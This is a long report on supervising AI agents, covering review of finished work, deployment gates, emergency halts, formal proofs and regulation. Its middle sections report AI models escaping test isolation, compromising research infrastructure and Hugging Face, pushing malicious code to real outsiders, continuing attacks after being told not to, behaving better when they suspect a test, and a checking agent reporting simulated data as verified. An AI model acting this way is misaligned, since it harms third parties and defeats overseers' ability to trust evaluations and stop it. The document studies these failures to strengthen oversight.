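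The new display did save time. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study was too small to measure these effects precisely, but Felder and colleagues similarly found that Waypoint's users felt more in control without doing better on a quiz.

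The list's design may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. A list based on independent evidence might work better.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and they have to redo the 20 percent of the agent's results that are wrong. Delegating the job saves time on average if checking each result takes less than 48 minutes. A reviewer who misses half of the errors saves more time because they redo less work, but one in ten of the final results is wrong.

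Checking isn't always much quicker than doing the work. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants redid the agent's task themselves using the web, and several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

How long it takes to check a result depends on what the person needs to confirm. They can confirm that a recipe contains tuna by opening it, but they have to search the site themselves to confirm that the agent found all the tuna appetisers. Five of the ten lists in the first study were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled to the appetiser section. A participant in the third study said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

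The cloud company's manager can read the new bill in seconds, but confirming that the agent deleted nothing important is harder. If the agent moved 10,000 files and lost 1 percent of them, a random sample of 50 would include a lost file only about 40 percent of the time. A sample of 300 would include one about 95 percent of the time, but checking them at a minute per file would take five hours and cost $500. The automatic restore test suggested for training would be cheaper and more thorough here too.

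### What happens to review when output doubles

Software companies already rely on inspecting finished work. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues are supposed to review it before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

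The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this cautious measure, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

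| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares suggest that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they read it carefully.

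This was a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but other evidence points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that used AI than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46 percent for the rest. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

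### Why a steady rate of reverted code proves little

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the study. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

However, developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If people read less of the code, they may notice a smaller share of the faults. Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 changes a month, 2 percent of them were faulty, and its developers found and reverted half of those. They reverted 10 changes, or 1 percent of the total, and left 10 faulty ones in place. Now the company merges 3,100 changes a month, 4 percent are faulty, and developers find and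 revert only a quarter of those. They revert 31 changes, which is still 1 percent of the total, but leave 93 faulty ones in place.

Revert rates also miss faults that developers repair with a new change, and code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such problems. It is equally possible that the AI reviewers caught as many faults as people used to, but the study did not measure this.

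### Whether people can still undo the damage

Reverting a change restores the old code, but it does not recover records the faulty code deleted or recall emails it sent. Inspecting finished work is therefore safest when the work has no effect until someone accepts it. A pull request normally meets this condition, as does a full shopping basket that the user has not paid for.

The cloud agent's work doesn't meet this condition, because the agent has already deleted the data by the time the manager sees the lower bill. If the company keeps deleted disks for 30 days, a weekly inspection can still save them. But 30 days isn't long enough for the server used to close the quarterly accounts, because staff might not notice it's missing until the end of the quarter. The company has to keep deleted data for longer than staff might take to notice a mistaken deletion. Keeping everything for 100 days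 would only delay part of the saving.

### Letting a computer check the proof

People don't have to read a mathematical proof if a computer can check it. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem. The proof took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, far more than anyone could review. A reader still has to confirm that Claude proved the right theorem by checking the definitions and the short statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2.

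The same method works for software. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. It doesn't matter if the AI invents a false step, because a proof checker will reject the proof and the AI can try again. Human and AI reviewers can both overlook a fault, but it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past a good checker.

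A program rarely comes with a specification as clear as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same items as the input, so human supervision shifts from the finished program to its specification.

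#### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided writing new specifications. They chose 123 open-source libraries that volunteers and companies already test by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. A short program called a harness passes each input to the library. Claude turned these tests into proofs that cover every input up to a fixed size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

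According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines and says people need to review essentially none of it. Some tests also check that the library gives the right result, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, and in those cases the proof covers that property too.

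The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the harnesses never use, larger inputs, or programs that run several threads at once. They apply only to versions compiled for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most importantly, if a library returns a wrong answer without crashing, the proof still holds unless the harness checks the answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the program that ignored refunds ran without crashing, so this kind of proof would not have exposed its defect.

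People also have to trust what the proof relies on, including the checker, the hardware and the formal model of the machine, all of which can contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the software that ran it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify a small operating system, which uncovered 11 bugs in the system and another in the processor model that the proof relied on. The proofs don't yet show that one program can't read another's data, or that every program will keep making progress.

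#### Judging the specification

A harness or a theorem is much shorter than the code and proof behind it, so a reviewer has time to read it slowly. The operating system, for instance, has 6,657 lines of code and a proof of about 1.6 million lines. But short specifications can be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them, although the people who compiled the set had accepted every one. Some of the disputes come from requirements that people can reasonably read in more than one way, and that ambiguity is a problem for anyone relying on a proof.

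Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, largely agree with Ammann that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to the specification and its assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the audit supports it. Davidad's search for bad outcomes that still meet the conditions would also help here. If it found a sorting program that always returns an empty list, the reviewer would know which requirement was missing.

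## Deciding whether and where a system is deployed

A deployment gate applies to every job a system might do, whereas a manager who inspects finished work can reject only the job inspected. The gate also takes little human time per task, because people decide once for each new model or permission.

Deployment gates protect people only if a system's behaviour before the decision predicts its behaviour afterwards, and if the system can do little harm before the decision is made. The people deciding must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing, and to reverse an approval that turns out to be wrong.

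### The gates from training to wider permissions

A developer first decides whether to start or continue a training run. It then decides whether testers may connect the model to real websites and services, whether staff may use it in their own work, and whether to release it to the public. After release, developers and customers can widen the model's access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers' policies schedule model evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The policies also provide for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

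OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards earlier for more dangerous models. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, OpenAI can't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also work during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced Astra as the first model rated "Critical". With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

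Developers can also release a system in stages. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Fortune (2026) linked the limited release to an executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models.

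The cloud company doesn't train models, but it controls its agent's permissions. It could let the agent only recommend changes for a full quarter, then let it resize servers, and finally let it delete disks that have a copy. If engineers spent 20 hours a month carrying out the recommendations, at $100 an hour, the company would still keep $8,000 of its $10,000 monthly saving during the trial. The trial has to include the end of a quarter because advice to switch off the quiet server would look sound until the last week.

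### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls the company tightened after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
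|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Tasks for outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI uses isolation as well as alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has other models continually try to break the isolation. Staff use greatly increases risk, even though it isn't visible to the public, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages, source code and the company's infrastructure. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions. It also replays past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. Public release involves more tests, including some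 by outsiders for the most capable models.

The company's leaders make the final decision. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

### Safety cases

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a system needs more than test scores. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability and makes rigorous arguments difficult.

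The cloud company could write a much simpler one. Its central claim might be that the agent cannot permanently destroy data the company needs. The company could show that the provider keeps deleted disks for 100 days and that a monthly test restores every file. A reviewer might ask whether the agent can change the 100-day setting. If it can, the argument fails, and the reviewer knows which permission to remove, which a score of 98 percent on a general safety test would not have shown.

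It is much harder to argue that a general-purpose model is safe, since nobody can list everything it might do. Developers also tend to promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level without saying what measurement would show they had succeeded. A safety case without such a standard can still expose a weak assumption, but reviewers have no clear point at which they must refuse deployment.

### Gates and emergency halts

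An emergency halt, unlike a gate, applies to a system that is already running and will continue until a person or a monitor stops it. A halt can limit harm but can't undo what the system did before it was stopped.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which stops the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. Stopping can take that long because the infrastructure checks whether a job has permission to run and briefly stores the answer. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models in research stops too. In that respect the system resembles a gate, because the models need permission to continue.

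An incident that September shows that a fast switch does not guarantee a fast shutdown. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training gained limited internet access through a faulty setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for about two and a half hours. An agent that issued a command every two seconds could issue 4,500 in that time, compared with about 18 in 35 seconds.

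OpenAI had already tried to limit how long people took to decide whether to halt a job. In August, it told staff to pause a job if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By November, the system automatically stopped a job when monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. People still supervise these automatic halts by choosing the triggers in advance.

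After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The halt led to another gate, because somebody had to decide that work could resume.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. AISI had to investigate its own testing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which each model had a permitted target but could also attack outsiders.

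Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. The rate was 1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. From these figures alone, a reviewer might conclude that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem.

However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Suspicion of being tested and better training could each explain part of the improvement.

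The difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to deploy a model. Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of evaluation runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 1 percent. Once deployed, the model has less reason to suspect a test, so its attack rate could be close to 10 percent.

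Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have expected its attacks to harm nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. In the real incident, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated, although they were real.

When Opus 5 held back from an attack, it mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it may start trying once it has better tools or wider access.

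Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. In a replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. These replays started just before the attack, so they don't show how often the model would begin one.

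Limited real use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how staff had tried a model built for very long tasks. It failed in ways the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from these failures and replayed a small set of the sessions with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Replaying real sessions seems a better guide than inventing scenarios, but the developer has to let some failures happen first.

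Rare failures are as hard to find by sampling test runs as by sampling moved files. A model that passes 300 realistic test runs could still fail on almost 1 percent of tasks, which would be nearly 1,000 failures a day if it handles 100,000 tasks daily.

### Harm before the gate

Incidents in 2026 showed that testing a model can be dangerous, although people often think of it as a safe period before the risky decision to release. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents acted without permission against real people or organisations in 10 of the AISI's 122 runs. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, where an error connected models to the open internet. In July, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, according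 to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. Severe incidents appear to be rare among the runs Anthropic examined. After an initial search for signs of internet access, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four already identified.

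Testers often remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. 吕 (2026) explains in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* that the UK's AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during testing and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A model can therefore reach real systems with fewer protections during testing than after release. The AISI concluded that people must now consider harm from agents in internal research as well as deliberate misuse of public models.

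OpenAI gives three reasons for keeping its research stage especially strict. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training. Researchers may run far larger groups of agents than customers do, and in one case OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one.

An approval step at public release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents. Developers need one before they connect a model to anything outside the test, and for the most capable models they need one before training continues. The AISI similarly says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

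### Whether the decision-maker can afford to refuse

OpenAI has halted a release at a late stage at least once, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a model planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed its next release by only weeks.

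Earlier gates can also be expensive. In August, OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

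Although Anthropic gives up six weeks of its own progress, the delay does much less to slow the field as a whole. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But that estimate doesn't count the delay's main purpose, which is to keep the weights from being stolen. If the extra weeks prevent a theft, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

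Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop. Amodei argues that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

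These refusals show that developers can bear some delay, but not how they would act if a refusal threatened the business. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both companies are heading towards stock market listings. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One legal restraint is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, as the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

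Customers can usually refuse more easily. The cloud company would lose at most $10,000 a month by not letting its agent run the delete command, and it could still use the agent's recommendations.

### Whether anyone can reverse the decision

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model or restrict what it does, and governments can force the developer to do so. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026.

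Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If a serious flaw is discovered, a developer can end access to a hosted model that day, but copies of a published one may stay in use for years. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before hosting it. The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for several months first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared.

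Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them but bypasses the deployment decision, which is a good reason for Anthropic to delay training until its security is better. Developers can't fully recall even a hosted model, because competitors may have trained their own models on its answers before it was withdrawn.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. These include AI in safety-related parts of regulated products, and systems for certain uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A system that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the cloud agent probably would not.

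The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risks and the setting, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on machines. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must confirm an identification, except in certain official uses.

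Although the Act uses the word "oversight", these powers include much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, but the provider has to meet the requirements before putting the system on the market. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most testers approved a dangerous command they could have refused, which suggests that the duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance will be the hardest to fulfil.

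Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models have separate obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet them and comply with a Californian law on frontier AI. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. After the incidents of 2026, internal use deserves at least as much attention as release.

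### Outside audits

A developer's own reviewers may share its blind spots and its interest in a quick release. Outsiders can check the reviewers' work only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The AISI included the model in its October study, after Anthropic had decided to release it.

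Later that September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

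Auditors could check whether a developer ran the tests it describes, whether anyone overruled a safety recommendation, and how long a halt takes. But the accord is voluntary and does not by itself prevent a company from releasing a model that its auditor has criticised. Amodei proposes laws that require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

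### How common rules change the cost

Under a common rule, a developer loses less ground to competitors when deployment is refused. Suppose one developer is eight weeks ahead of its closest rival. If it alone waits six weeks at a gate, its lead falls to two weeks, and a second six-week wait would put it four weeks behind. If both must wait, the lead stays at eight weeks. OpenAI similarly argues for shared limits on the grounds that each developer would know what its rivals had to do, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

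Both developers would still lose six weeks of sales, and any developer outside the rules would gain six weeks on them. Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-month lead would allow about four such waits before Chinese developers caught up, if they continued at full speed. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that US rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Lifland nevertheless thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

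Common rules could also produce much longer delays than a single company can. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that a cap limit the share spent on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely rapid AI progress) by a year. That figure is not directly comparable with the two to three days estimated for Anthropic's delay, because the cap is a far deeper cut and the forecasts concern different events.

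A rule also needs a measure that developers can't easily manipulate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but point out that a developer could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

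A model could pass alignment tests by recognising them, and competition would give developers little reason to check for this. Regulators could set firmer requirements for things that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as whether hired attackers can break its isolation and how many seconds it takes to stop producing output after an order to halt, as measured by an auditor.

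## Comparing the points of supervision for safety and competitiveness

Supervision at any of the six points can prevent some harm, but it always takes time that people could spend on something else. A company that has time for only one review of each task needs to know which review would be most useful.

### What a review is worth

The value of a review is roughly the loss it prevents minus the cost of the reviewer's time:

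value = p × L × v × c × r − t × w

Here p is the chance that the task contains a serious error, and L is the loss the error would cause. v is the share of such errors visible at that point, c is the share of visible errors that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of caught errors whose harm the reviewer can still prevent. The review takes t minutes, and each minute costs w. The product v × c × r has the same role as Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation.

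Suppose the cloud agent is given a task that takes 60 actions and has a 10 percent chance of an error that costs $20,000. Without review, the expected loss is $2,000. Reviewers cost $1.50 a minute.

| What people review | Minutes | Visible | Caught | Preventable | Loss prevented | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 10 | 50% | 60% | 100% | $600 | $15 | $585 |
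| Every action | 20 | 90% | 14% | 100% | $252 | $30 | $222 |
| The finished work | 30 | 95% | 50% | 30% | $285 | $45 | $240 |

Of these inputs, only the 14 percent comes from an experiment, in which Anthropic measured how many testers refused a dangerous command. The others are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

The ranking depends heavily on these guesses. If only 5 percent of errors show in the plan, plan review is worth $45 and drops from first place to last. It stays first as long as at least 22 percent of errors show. A figure of 5 percent is plausible if the plan consists of steps like "remove unused database tables", which leave the dangerous decisions for later.

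The other reviews can also be much improved. If the people approving actions caught 60 percent of visible errors, about the rate of the most successful group in Yan's experiment, their review would be worth $1,050. If the company kept deleted data long enough to reverse every mistake, inspecting the finished work would be worth $905. Fixing the weakest part of an existing review may therefore help more than moving it to another point.

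Time matters little in this example because so much money is at stake. With the same 10 percent chance of an error, plan review pays for itself if the possible loss exceeds $500. That threshold rises to about $2,400 for approving every action and about $3,200 for inspecting the finished work.

An engineer's attention is more valuable when they supervise many agents, because a minute spent on one task can't be spent on the others. Suppose ten identical tasks are waiting and the engineer has an hour. The engineer could review six plans, for a total value of $3,510; approve the actions in three tasks, for a total value of $666; or inspect two finished tasks, for a total value of $480.

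*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which several agents share one person. Each agent can search for missing information, continue with other work or ask the person a question. The paper's method penalizes each question for the attention it uses, so agents search more and ask less when the person is busy. Its advantage over a method that ignores the queue grows with the number of tasks. The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention, because an agent that can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself may ask more often and still be more efficient overall.

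The model leaves out the harm reviewers do. Some participants in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju made correct plans worse by editing them. If a reviewer spoiled 3 percent of sound tasks at a cost of $1,000 each, the average cost would be $27 per task, more than the cost of the ten minutes of plan review.

Some losses, such as the exposure of medical records, also have no agreed price. *READY or Not* (2026) starts instead from a target for how reliable the person and the agent must be together, looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it, and tests that policy on cases set aside for the purpose. An agent that gets 80 percent of cases right could meet a high target if the policy reliably sends the other 20 percent to a person.

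### When errors enter a task

The guess that most affects the example's result is how many errors show in the plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It examines 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, and identifies the earliest error that led to each failure and the phase of work in which that error arose.

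| Phase in which the error entered | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task and its limits | 13 | 14% |
| Planning and deciding | 24 | 25% |
| Carrying out steps | 34 | 36% |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 11% |
| Checking | 9 | 9% |
| Recovering from problems | 4 | 4% |
| Delivering the result | 1 | 1% |

Errors tended to occur early. In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median distance from the error to the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In a task of 60 actions, that would mean an error around action 11 and a visible failure about 40 actions later.

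However, an early error doesn't always show in the plan. Only 37 of the 95 errors, or 39 percent, arose while the agents were setting up the task or planning. If 39 percent of errors were visible in the plan, plan review would be worth $453 in the example and would still rank first. That percentage is probably too high, because agents also planned in the middle of runs, and a reviewer who sees only the initial plan can't see those later decisions.

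These results also support a check soon after the work begins. Someone who reviewed the first 15 of 60 actions could see where at least half of such errors enter, before the agent built another 45 actions on them. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models the choice of when to check mathematically. In its model, a person reviews only some of an agent's drafts, and the feedback can correct the current draft and guide later ones. The best schedule minimises the effort of reviewing plus the loss from work that doesn't match what the person wanted.

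In 72 percent of the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a message or observation that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of all runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

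This suggests that a supervisor should read the evidence an agent has collected as well as its conclusions. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent AI reviewer with access to the unused evidence could have caught 74 percent of the errors, compared with 33 percent for human review. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others it would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions. The researchers did not rerun the tasks with these safeguards, so the figures are estimates.

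An AI, Anthropic's Claude, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not have people label the same runs to test its consistency. Claude placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59 percent of the 88 runs, although the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first one. The sample also contains only failures. Successful runs may contain as many observations that seem to contradict the agent, and a reviewer who pursued every one would then raise many false alarms.

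The failures were unintentional mistakes, such as invented facts and misread pages. A system trying to cause harm could choose when to act and avoid leaving evidence. The study also provides little evidence about irreversible damage, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents never touched a shared or outside system.

### Whether people stay able to catch errors

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how much of the work is automated. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation on tasks such as process control and aviation. It used the four functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Automation counted as greater if the machine took over more of a function or a later function.

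The researchers measured the relationship between automation and performance with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

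People and machines together performed better with more automation as long as it worked. When it failed and people had to take over, those who had relied on more automation did worse. This trade-off was most likely once machines moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was 0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people who still choose the actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation.

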